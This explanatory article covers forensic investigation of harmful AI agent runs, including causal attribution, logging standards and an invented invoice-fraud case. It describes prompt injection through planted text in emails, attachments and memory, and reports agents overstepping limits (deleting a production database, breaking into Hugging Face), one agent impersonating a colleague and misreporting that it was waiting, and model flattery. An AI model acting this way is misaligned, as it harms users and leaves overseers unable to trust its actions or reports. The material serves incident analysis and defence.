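# Forensic reconstruction of causal chains in multi-step AI agent failures

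## What is an agent failure, and what does an investigator have to explain?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result, and then chooses the next action until it stops. People now use agents to write software, handle mail and move money, and some of the agents' actions cause harm. Forensic reconstruction means finding out afterwards how the harm happened. The investigator starts from an outcome, such as a deleted database or a payment to a stranger, and works back through the agent's steps to whatever triggered them. The trigger may be the user's request, a web page, a stored note, a message from another agent, or text that an attacker planted for the agent to read.

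Cases are becoming more common. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gathered public reports of incidents in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of the 199 incidents that met its criteria, 63 date from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. In the most widely covered one, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. News stories and company posts about such incidents usually describe the outcome but rarely explain how it happened.

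### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM is a large language model. All the text the model receives at each turn of the loop is called its context, which includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, and the earlier steps with their results. The model then produces more text, which may include written reasoning (also called a chain of thought) and a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, search, read a file, send a message or make a payment. Ordinary software around the model, known as scaffolding, carries out the call and adds the result to the context, and the next turn begins.

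Apart from the model's training and some randomness in how it picks words, everything that shapes a step has to reach the model through the context. This tells the investigator where to look, but the search is difficult because so much ends up there. Many agents retrieve content as they work, following file names and links to documents that nobody chose in advance. Some also save notes outside the context, called a memory, and read them back later, perhaps in a different session. When a run grows long, the scaffolding may replace the older part of the context with a summary, and Anthropic warns that overly aggressive summarising can lose details that turn out to matter only later.

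Agents also pass work to one another. In a handoff, a main agent gives part of the job to a sub-agent that has its own context. The sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) and return a summary of one or two thousand. The main agent works from the summary and never sees the documents the sub-agent read.

Instructions and data reach an agent as the same kind of text, so an outsider can try to pass off one as the other. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes this attack as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model through text placed in its context. Such text is an injected instruction if the agent treats it as an order. Early examples were blunt commands in places like a Wikipedia article. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the effective ones now look more like the confidence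 tricks people play on each other. One email posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and stated that the reader's AI assistant was fully authorised to submit an employee's details to a "compliance" system. The attack worked in half of the tests with a particular user request. Filters that scan incoming text tend to miss such attacks because they would have to detect a lie, often without the necessary background information.

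Memory can delay the harm from an attack. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes two-phase attacks, in which malicious text enters a memory or document store in one run and causes harm in a later one. An attacker may also edit the stored document directly, leaving only the harmful run to observe.

### An invented payment case

The following case is invented, and its steps are deliberately ordinary.

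1. A user asks a purchasing agent to pay Friday's invoices.
2. The purchasing agent, which is the main agent here, hands "collect the invoices" to a mail sub-agent.
3. The sub-agent opens an attachment containing a planted sentence that gives a new bank account for a supplier.
4. The sub-agent returns a summary that states the new account as fact, without its source.
5. The main agent changes the supplier's payee record.
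6. The main agent pays 48,200 euros into the new account.
7. The main agent reports success to the user.

People also fall for this trick. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes an Australian construction firm that paid an invoice for AU$900,000 in 2024. The invoice came from the supplier's real email address, but criminals had broken into the supplier's system and changed the account details. The firm's bank recovered most of the money.

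### Where the failure begins

Taken alone, step 6 contains no mistake, because the agent paid a due invoice into the account on file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses three terms from engineering: a fault is a candidate cause, an error is a deviation in the system's state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. Here the failure is the transfer at step 6. The error is the wrong account number, which appears first in the summary and then in the payee record. The candidate fault is either the planted sentence at step 3 or the sub-agent's unsourced summary of it at step 4.

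The same study describes a run in a simulated software company with no attacker. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An investigator who looked only at those turns would see an agent waiting for a reply and miss the earlier renaming and misdirected message.

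Across 88 failed question-answering runs, the study places the origin of the fault at a median of 18% of the way through the run, with the visible symptom appearing a further 67% of the run later. Commonly, one agent forms a wrong belief and sends it to another agent, and the belief then leads to an action. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the annotation, and the study has no figure for agreement among human annotators, so the exact fractions are less reliable than the general picture. But Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs of coding agents by hand and similarly found that failures typically begin within the first few steps and often stay hidden until recovery is no longer possible. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* lists "the potential for compounding errors" as a drawback of letting agents work autonomously, and these failures seem to be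 examples of it.

Early errors might matter less if agents caught them. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in total. In 72% of them, the transcript (the agent-side record of inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs) contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred. No agent acted on the evidence in 88% of the runs that contained it. In the payment case, the equivalent evidence was the supplier's old account number, which was in the payee record until step 5 overwrote it.

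The chain can also start before the agent does anything. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. According to the report on the incident, the cause was an existing setup in which development work shared a database with the live site. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang, Alam and colleagues catalogued, 62 had no attacker. Their catalogue relies on public reports and may well undercount attacks that nobody noticed, but it is reason enough not to begin an investigation by looking for an intruder.

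### Three questions

In the payment case, an investigator has to explain what happened, which input caused which step, and why the agent responded to that input as it did. These questions require different evidence, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

An account of what happened gives the events in order. The sub-agent opened an attachment, the payee record changed, and the bank received a payment order. An investigator can establish this from transcripts, mail servers and bank records, which often include times.

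It is harder to establish which input caused which step. The payee record changed after the summary arrived, but that does not prove the summary caused the change. The new account number could also have come from an old note in memory or an earlier message from the user. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical financial assistant that steers clients toward a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. Poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, an injected instruction, a model update, and weak controls on the transaction tool would each explain the failure.

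If the investigator establishes that the planted sentence led to the payment, they must still explain why the sub-agent passed the sentence on as fact. A different model, or the same model on another attempt, might have flagged it.

Ordinary intrusion forensics mainly establishes what happened. Investigators copy disks, collect logs and network traffic, and build a timeline. They also trace causes, and the timeline and program code together can explain much of an incident because conventional code largely determines what a program does with a given input. In the payment case, a complete timeline could show no intruder on the company's systems. The agent used its own credentials and tools it had permission to use, and the only hostile object was a sentence in an attachment. A language model processed that sentence before the agent made the payment, and no one can tell from the model's code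 how it will respond to a given sentence.

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The same request for a reminder sometimes produced a scheduled job and sometimes an edit to a file of periodic tasks, even though they had fixed every variable they could control. They therefore separate the factual record of actions from attribution, which they regard as interpretation. Their central question is "what the agent actually did versus what the user requested, knew, or intended", which goes beyond events on the machine. They conclude that even a complete set of inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation.

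The older methods are still useful. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that the established guides, including the US standard NIST SP 800-86 and the international standards ISO/IEC 27037 and 27043, already cover short-lived evidence and chain of custody. They criticize the guides for not describing in detail the evidence specific to AI systems, such as prompts, retrieved text and records of tool calls.

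### A framework for sorting causes

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of a failure into three groups of factors. The approach borrows from accident investigation, in particular from an aviation scheme that traces crashes from organisational influences down to the unsafe act.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same between uses: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding. One bad system factor can cause a class of incidents, and even the developer may struggle to find it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have together caused the problem.

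Contextual factors are specific to the particular deployment. They cover how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had, and what information reached it, including any injected instructions.

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. Their example is a coding assistant adding payments to a website. It might overlook a component that already exists (observation) or fail to grasp that a subscription means charging the customer repeatedly (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one was available (decision-making) or leave out error handling (action execution). The term "cognitive" does not imply a human-like mind. In the causal chain, these errors are closest to the harm, and they result from the system and its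 context.

To examine system factors, investigators need system prompts, scaffolding logs, documentation and change logs. For contextual factors, they need the user's prompt, the outside content the agent read, and details of the tools, including their state before and after. Cognitive errors have no dedicated type of evidence, so investigators have to infer them from the written reasoning, the outputs and the log metadata, or by rerunning the same model. Ezell and colleagues caution that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action.

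Sorted this way, the payment case yields at least these hypotheses:

| Factor | Hypothesis in the payment case | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System: scaffolding | No filter examines text from attachments before the model reads it | Scaffolding code and logs |
| System: system prompt | The sub-agent's standing instructions do not require a source for each fact | System prompts of both agents |
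| System: training | The model accepts claims in documents too readily | Training documentation; access to the same model version |
| Contextual: information | The attachment contained a false account number | The attachment as the sub-agent received it |
| Contextual: tools | One agent could both change a payee and pay it | Tool permissions; the payee record before and after |
| Contextual: task definition | The user gave no rule for changed bank details | The user's request |
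| Cognitive: observation | The main agent overlooked the conflict with the old account number | Its context and reasoning at step 5 |
| Cognitive: understanding | The sub-agent took a claim in an attachment for an established fact | Its reasoning and summary at steps 3 and 4 |
| Cognitive: decision-making | The main agent did not consider asking the user first | Its reasoning at step 5 |
| Cognitive: action execution | The main agent reported success without checking who owned the account | Its tool calls at steps 6 and 7 |

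This is useful mostly because it keeps an investigation from ending too soon. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI, adopts the idea for that reason. If a report stops at "the chatbot hallucinated", an insurer cannot tell whether the cause was poisoned training data or a flawed system prompt, which need different precautions.

How fully an investigator can sort the factors behind a failure depends on what information they can access. Ezell and colleagues tried to do this for EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data without any action by the user. They could tell from public information that the email was a contextual factor and that the scaffolding had not caught it. They could not determine the cognitive factor, because Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden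 commands from the user's requests, or it may have identified them and complied anyway. Determining which happened would require activity logs and reasoning traces that Microsoft's public advisories did not include.

The groups also overlap. A missing check on new bank details could count as a scaffolding problem or a tool problem, and Ezell and colleagues advise filing a factor wherever it best helps someone find a fix. The framework also has no rule for weighing one factor against another, which is a more serious limit for forensic work. Every row of the table could be true at once. A clean attachment would have prevented the transfer, and a mandatory phone call to the supplier or a summary that named its source might well have prevented it too. Ezell and colleagues present their scheme as a way to generate hypotheses, and choosing which of them to call the cause depends on how one defines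 a cause.

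## What counts as the cause of a harmful step?

The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and tort law (the law of civil wrongs).

In the payment case the test is easy to apply, but it counts too many events as causes. The sub-agent would have had no false account number to pass on without the planted sentence, and the main agent would probably have left the payee record alone without the unsourced summary. The user's request also passes the test, because no agent would have opened the mail without it, but nobody would call a request to pay Friday's invoices the cause of a fraud. The test provides no way to rank the events that pass it.

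The but-for test can also identify too few causes. Suppose the fraudster had sent a separate email with the same account number, and the sub-agent had read both the email and the attachment before writing its summary. If the investigator removes only one of them, the payment still goes to the fraudster because of the other, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a payment business in which messages between the payment processor, the ledger and other systems can arrive late or not at all. In 70 test episodes, Sharma planted two faults, each of which was enough to cause the loss. Repairing one fault at a time never identified the cause, while searching for the smallest set of faults whose joint repair removed the loss identified it in all 70. The simulated agents were fixed programs, not language models, and one-at-a-time repair failed every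 time because of how Sharma built the episodes. But an investigator who removes a language-model agent's inputs one by one can likewise end up wrongly ruling out all of them.

### The Halpern–Pearl account

An influential repair comes from two computer scientists. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, keep the but-for question but let the investigator ask it in a slightly altered situation. They first describe the case as a model, which is a set of variables (was the sentence in the attachment? did the payee record change?) with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Within the model, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

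1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted contingency, changing the event would change the outcome.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Lighting a match may cause a fire, but "lighting a match and sneezing" does not count as the cause.

Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "permitted". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) works through a standard example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test. If we suppose that Billy had not thrown, the outcome does depend on Suzy's throw, but supposing that Suzy had not thrown makes Billy's throw a cause in the same way, even though his rock hit nothing.

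Halpern's solution is to let the investigator hold facts fixed, but only at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and supposes that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle when he does not throw, whatever actual facts the investigator holds fixed.

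The payment case would have the same structure if the second email had been waiting in the inbox and the sub-agent would have opened it only if the attachment contained no bank details. The planted sentence would then be a cause and the email would not, because the email never entered the agent's context. An investigator needs a record of what the sub-agent opened to establish this, because the final payment would look the same whichever one caused it.

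If the sub-agent read both messages and either would have been enough, the versions of the account disagree. Halpern and Pearl's version counts each message as a cause, because the payment depends on each one when the other is absent. Under Halpern's stricter version, the two messages together are the cause and each is only part of it. If the agent needed both messages, for example because it changes bank details only after a second message confirms them, every version counts each message as a cause. The difference matters in practice because a filter that blocks one message prevents the payment only if the agent needs both.

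Sharma instead divides responsibility among the factors, as does *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026). Both use the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds to the harm over every possible order of adding the factors. If either of two messages alone would have caused the harm, each receives half of the loss, or 24,100 euros. Each also receives half if the agent needed both messages, so an investigator who reports only the shares loses the distinction that Halpern's version preserves.

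A verdict about causation also depends on the causal model the investigator uses. Halpern and Pearl give the example of oxygen in a fire. If the modeller leaves oxygen in the background, it cannot be a cause, but someone investigating fires on Mount Everest might well include it. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) accepts that judgments of actual causation are to this extent subjective. Halpern and Pearl regard this dependence as an advantage because it lets people argue about which model describes the case better. An investigator who leaves the agent's tool permissions out of the model has already ruled them out as a cause of the loss.

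### The decisive step

Research on failed agent runs mostly focuses on finding a single cause. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. That step is called the decisive step, and two definitions of it lead to different steps in the payment case.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give the more widely used definition in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, which also introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They call an agent's mistake decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with a correct action in place of the mistake. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest.

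Under this definition, the decisive step in the payment case is step 4, the sub-agent's unsourced summary. Delegating the invoice collection at step 2 and opening the attachment at step 3 were not mistakes. A correct summary would have listed the attachment as the only source of the new account number, and the main agent could have checked the number before paying.

Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive mistake imagines a run in which the mistake is corrected and the later steps are also made correct. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, even a harmless one, because nothing goes wrong afterwards. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead re-executes the later steps, so the system has to recover by itself. *DeFA* (2026) adds the question of whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point.

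Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that treating the earliest mistake as the cause is a convention. *DCFA* (2026) defends that step as the most useful place to make a repair, and contrasts this target with those of projects that look for mistakes that set off a cascade or that catalogue every error in a run. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* weighs how directly each explains the failure. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still follow the convention.

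Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, ask instead when failure became inevitable. In lightly simplified notation, their definition is:

t∗ = min { t : Ω(τ[1…t] ⊕ τ′) = 0 for every τ′ in C(τ[1…t]) }

In this formula, t is a step number and τ[1…t] is the run through step t. C(τ[1…t]) is the set of feasible continuations from there, τ′ is any one of them, and ⊕ joins it to the steps already taken. Ω is the result of the completed run, with 0 for failure and 1 for success (the reverse of Zhang and colleagues' coding). The decisive step t∗ is the earliest step (the minimum t) after which every feasible continuation fails, and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

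In the payment case this is step 6. After step 5 the payee record was wrong, but the main agent could still have checked the change with the supplier and reversed it. Once it had sent the payment, no later step could prevent the transfer. This result is a little odd because step 6 contains no mistake on its own. Choosing step 6 also moves responsibility from the mail sub-agent to the main agent. A developer following Zhang and colleagues would make sub-agents cite their sources, while one following Chen and colleagues would add a check before payment, and both changes seem worth making.

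The answer depends on what counts as a failure. If the failure is the transfer, it can no longer be avoided after step 6. If the failure is a permanent loss, there may still be time to recall the money, as the Australian firm's bank largely managed to do. The answer also depends on which continuations are feasible. A language model picks its words partly by chance, so a tiny chance of rescue usually remains until the agent does something irreversible.

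Chen and colleagues partly deal with this by adding a rule about roles. If a verifier is supposed to catch an invented fact and misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier's step. Suppose the company had put a checking agent between steps 4 and 5, and it had approved the new account. The approval would then be the decisive step, even though the main agent might still have noticed the error by luck. The rule is sensible, but the formula does not include it, so "feasible" has to mean something narrower than "possible".

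Human experts also disagree about which steps cause a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every failure-inducing step in 289 runs, deliberately without being given a perspective to judge from. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. If an agent starts by writing code, an analyst who expects it to search the web first may see a mistake, while another analyst may not. Chen and colleagues, whose benchmark uses a stated definition, report initial agreement on steps of 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a shared definition would remove some of the disagreement, though not all of it.

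Neither definition makes the planted sentence the decisive step, because both choose among the agents' actions and the sentence is an input. That may suit a developer, who can change the agent but not the fraudster, though it is a serious gap for an investigator. Sharma's simulation shows how large the resulting error can be. In one example, a message confirming a customer's payment gets lost, the agent closes the case, and the customer pays for goods that never arrive. An attribution method that can alter only the agent's actions has to attribute the loss to one of them. It did so in all 365 episodes where faulty messages caused the loss, and repairing the step it picked recovered none of the money. Shah's toolkit can in principle avoid this error because one of its operations replaces the result of a tool call, so an investigator could swap the poisoned attachment for a clean one.

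### Causes that change the odds

With a language model, there is usually no single outcome that would have followed without a given input, yet each test so far depends on there being one. Given the same attachment twice, the sub-agent might flag the new account number once and pass it on the other time.

Philosophers met this problem with examples such as smoking, which causes lung cancer although many smokers never develop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the basic idea as an inequality: C is a cause of E if P(E | C) > P(E | not C), meaning that E is more probable when C occurs than when it does not. The size of the effect is then a difference between two probabilities:

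effect = P(harm | input present) − P(harm | input absent)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agents pay the false account in 62 of 100 runs with the attachment as it arrived, and in 3 of 100 with the planted sentence removed. The effect is 0.62 − 0.03 = 0.59. The sentence is a cause even though the agents didn't pay the false account in 38 of the runs with it and did pay in 3 of the runs without it.

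The inequality alone does not show that the input caused the harmful step. A storm is more probable when the barometer is falling, but low air pressure causes both. Likewise, planted sentences might tend to arrive in emails that also press for urgent payment, and the urgency could be causing the harmful step. The two probabilities therefore have to come from runs in which someone sets the input and changes nothing else. Researchers write this intervention as do(·), and estimating the probabilities requires rerunning the agent many times.

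Even a well-measured difference shows only what the sentence tends to do. It doesn't establish actual causation on this particular Friday, because the run under investigation could be one of the few that would have gone wrong anyway. A transcript showing the number passing from the attachment into the summary would do much to settle that question.

Shah assesses individual steps by comparing new runs with the actual run. The investigator keeps everything before a step, lets the model choose again at that step, and continues to the end. The harm occurred in the actual run, so its value there is 1. If the sub-agent wrote its summary again 100 times and 35 of those runs ended in the wrong payment, the effect of choosing again would be 0.35 − 1 = −0.65, and the outcome would have depended a good deal on chance at step 4. If 98 runs still failed, the harm was close to settled before the sub-agent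 wrote anything, and the explanation lies in the input, the instructions or the model. A small effect does not rule out a step as a cause, however. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) points out that if a model would make the same choice every time, choosing again has no effect, however decisive the choice was.

Even with probabilities, an investigator still has to choose a definition of the cause. Shah defines the decisive step as the latest one at which choosing again still detectably changes the outcome. Mahale compared this rule with one that picks the step whose own action made the largest difference, using a simple artificial chain of four steps: a retrieval, a tool call that usually copied the retrieved value, and two steps with no effect on the result. Over 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule picked the tool call every time, while the other rule picked the retrieval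 in 52. Mahale does not treat either answer as wrong. Shah's rule finds where the outcome became fixed, and the other finds where the difference came from, so anyone who reports a decisive step has to state which they mean.

### From cause to blame

Sorting causes by the part they played is useful in practice. A trigger is the event that set this run on its harmful path, here the planted sentence. A contributing condition is a standing fact that allowed the trigger to cause harm, such as excessive permissions that let one agent both change a payee and pay it. A missing safeguard is a check that would have interrupted the chain, such as a mandatory phone call to the supplier.

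All of these can pass the but-for test, so the sorting does not measure how strongly each contributed. The trigger explains why the company lost money on that Friday and through that supplier. The permissions and the missing phone call explain why a similar sentence about any other supplier could have caused the same kind of loss. For that reason, reports often concentrate on the standing facts. In the Replit case, the agent's command triggered the deletion, but the report on the incident attributed it to the shared database.

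The but-for test can also fail when safeguards are missing. Suppose the payment software raised no alert when bank details changed, and nobody had the job of reading alerts. Neither adding the alert nor appointing a reader would have stopped the payment on its own, so neither omission passes the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts mostly impose no liability for omissions of this kind. But if two people at fault each act in a way that would have caused the harm alone, courts hold both liable, although neither act passes the test.

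Legal responsibility requires more than causation. Anglo-American law also requires proximate cause, which concerns matters such as how direct and foreseeable the harm was. A later human act can break the chain between an earlier act and the harm if the person acts voluntarily, independently and with serious fault. Because the fraudster planted the sentence after the company gave the agent its permissions, a court might treat the fraud as breaking the chain from the company's decision to the loss, even though narrower permissions would have prevented the loss. Or it might find that the company, or the agent's developer, had a duty to guard against exactly this fraud. The agent's bad choice at step 4 does not fit the rule about breaking the chain, because that rule concerns human acts.

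*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) traces accountability from the developer through the operator, the user, the agent and its tools to the final action, with no link obviously responsible. It warns that attackers can design attacks to spread responsibility as thinly as possible. Assigning blame in the payment case would require facts that even a perfect reconstruction of the seven steps would not contain: who had agreed to check new bank details, whether anyone had warned the company about this kind of fraud, and what the developer had promised about the agent.

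## What records does an agent leave, and what is usually missing?

How much of a run an investigator can reconstruct depends on what was saved at the time. A language model retains nothing between calls, so every record comes from the scaffolding, the company that hosts the model, or the tools the agent used. Developers mostly set up these records to find bugs and control costs, and a log that works well for both purposes can still omit the sentence that caused a loss.

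### The layers of the record

The most useful single record is the model request, the complete text and settings that the scaffolding sent to the model at one step. Since the model has no other input, the request shows which inputs could have caused that step. In the payment case, the planted sentence could have led directly to the summary only if it appears in the sub-agent's request at step 4, and even then its presence doesn't prove that it did. The model's response contains the action it selected, along with its written reasoning if the provider returns any.

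An investigator wants both the tool call as the model wrote it and the log of what the tool ran and returned. Comparing the two shows whether the model made a bad choice or the software had a bug. If the main agent asked to pay the old account and the bank received an order for the new one, the error happened after the model wrote the call.

Retrieval records contain the agent's search query, the documents returned and their ranking. They help explain where a piece of text came from and why the agent saw it. A sub-agent that searched the mailbox for "invoice" would have found the attachment during its normal work, but a search for "new bank details" would suggest that something had already prompted it to look for them.

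A record of memory writes helps investigators trace information across runs. It should identify the step that wrote each note and what the agent was reading at the time. Otherwise, an investigator who finds the false account number in memory cannot tell whether it came from a user, an earlier attachment or another agent.

With a record of each handoff, an investigator can compare the attachment with the sub-agent's summary, and the summary with the main agent's request, to find where the account number's source was left out.

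Approval records show whether a person had a chance to stop the action, and they are much more useful if they include what that person saw. For example, a manager who approved "pay Friday's invoices" did not necessarily approve a new bank account. Credential records show whose authority the agent used and can separate its actions from those of a person or program sharing the same login. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers also record how the agent got its access, since it may have used the user's credentials, the developer's, or an account it created.

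Finally, an investigator needs the versions of the model, the system prompt and the scaffolding to check whether a recent change explains the failure and to rerun the agent as it was when it failed. The model name in the developer's settings may not identify the version, because a provider can serve different versions under one name.

Even a complete set of records does not establish which inputs influenced a step. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes these from the inputs that justified it. Its example is a false item in memory, which can cause an action without supporting it. Similarly, the planted sentence may have caused the summary, but it was never good evidence for the account number. A log that lists the attachment as the number's "source" does not distinguish influence from justification.

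### What the common logging standard records

Many tools for monitoring software use the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with its start and end times. Spans link to parent spans, forming a tree called a trace. In OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a coding assistant's trace has one span for the agent at the top, with a child span for each model call and tool call.

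By default, the spans don't contain the text, which makes that structure much less useful to an investigator. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* (April 2026 version) labels each field on a scale from "required" to "opt-in", and nearly everything the model read or wrote is opt-in. The companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, treats the text of an agent's run the same way.

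| Operation | Recorded by default, where available | Recorded only if someone switches it on |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | Provider, model requested, model served, settings such as temperature, token counts, reason for stopping | System prompt, input messages, output messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name, type and description, call identifier, type of any error | Arguments, result |
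| Retrieval | Data source, type of any error | Search query, documents returned |
| Agent run | Agent name, identifier and version, conversation identifier, token counts | System prompt, input and output messages |

For a model call, the specification unconditionally requires only the kind of operation and the provider's name, so other fields may be missing. Even the provider's name is the logging software's best guess. The separate fields for the requested and served models are helpful because the two can differ. In one of the specification's examples, a request for "gpt-4" gets a response from "gpt-4-0613".

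In the payment case, a default trace would show that the main agent called its model, that the model stopped to use a tool, and that a tool for editing payees ran for a fraction of a second without an error. It would not contain the old or new account number. A jump in the sub-agent's input tokens might indicate that it had opened a long attachment, but the trace would contain little else that pointed to the planted sentence.

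OpenTelemetry chose this default because the text is bulky and often sensitive, regulations may restrict its storage, and engineers who monitor a system for faults should not necessarily read its users' messages. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the text separately, with tighter access, and putting only a reference to it on the span.

Even with content recording switched on, a retrieval record can follow the specification and still omit the text of the documents. Each document in the record should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, and the specification's example includes nothing else. The April fields for model calls, tool calls and retrievals also don't cover a person's approval or the credential a tool used, so a developer who wants to record those has to add fields for them.

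OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the site of the software vendor TrueFoundry, the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and no official release. By then they also covered memory operations and planning, and capturing message content was still opt-in.

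When a field in a trace is empty, the text may still exist elsewhere. The agent's software may save a separate transcript, and the model provider may hold a copy of the request. An investigator should ask for all of these records early, because they may expire on different dates.

### How the gaps arise

A developer may save every part of a prompt but not the final text sent to the model. Scaffolding typically inserts the parts into a template and may cut or filter some of them to save space, so an investigator needs the same template and the same version of the scaffolding code to reconstruct the prompt. If the log contains a sentence that the scaffolding removed, the investigator may wrongly conclude that the model received it. Logging software can also shorten messages, which OpenTelemetry permits, and the investigator may then wrongly conclude that the model never received the missing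 text.

If the log records only a web address or document identifier for retrieved material, the investigator has to fetch the document again, and by then somebody may have edited it, especially an attacker with a reason to hide the original. Mail servers usually keep emails as they arrived, but if an email links to an invoice on a website, that invoice can be edited like any other page.

The company that ran the agent may never have received the model's written reasoning. Some providers return only a summary, or nothing, so the customer cannot log the full text. Wang notes that the agent spans do not expose a model's private reasoning either. The full text might not reliably show why the agent acted, but an investigator who has only a summary cannot check whether the model mentioned the changed bank details.

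Missing timestamps are a smaller gap when only one system is involved. A transcript saved as a plain list of messages gives the order of one agent's steps, which is often enough, but it does not show whether the sub-agent's summary arrived before or after somebody edited the payee record through the accounting software. OpenTelemetry spans have timestamps, but these come from each machine's own clock, and two clocks can differ by more than the time between two steps.

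When one agent calls another, or calls a tool on a different server, the two programs' records are linked only if the first sends an identifier with the request and the second attaches it to its own spans. Otherwise, the sub-agent's work appears as a separate trace with no parent. OpenTelemetry now has conventions for carrying the identifier across the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, but Wang cautions that not every implementation follows them.

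*Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, an issue filed by developers of the open-source website software Drupal, describes a milder version of the problem. Drupal's AI code recorded which call belonged to which, but in text labels with undocumented prefixes. Every program that displayed the records needed its own logic to group the calls, and one change introduced a new prefix that none of those programs could read. An investigator who knew to look could still recover these links from the raw data.

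When the scaffolding replaces earlier steps in the agent's context with a summary, a transcript saved at the end of the run may contain only the summary. The model usually writes that summary and can introduce errors. Unless the log has both the original text and the summary, the investigator cannot tell whether a false statement came from a document or from the summarising.

Some steps leave no span. Monitoring systems often keep only a sample of their traces to save money, and the sample may not include the harmful run. Applications also often run tools directly from their own code, which automatic logging does not reach, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add logging for those calls by hand. The absence of a tool call from a trace is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't make it.

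Even a complete record may be deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025, when Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. Approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could also arrange for the provider to store nothing except what the law required. These terms may have changed since. A fraud like the one in the payment case may go unnoticed until the real supplier asks why nobody has paid, which could easily take more than 30 days. The problem is worse for attacks through memory, because the text may have entered the memory in a run months before the one that caused the harm.

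There seems to be no sound published measurement of how common each of these gaps is for agents in actual use. A figure from research benchmarks would not be a good substitute, since researchers generally design their agents to leave full transcripts. The survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues comes nearest, but it covers published systems and benchmarks. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from source to action, and few of the works report protecting their records against tampering. The authors selected and coded the works themselves without an independent second coder, so these findings are best read as describing where research has concentrated.

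### What a missing record costs in the payment case

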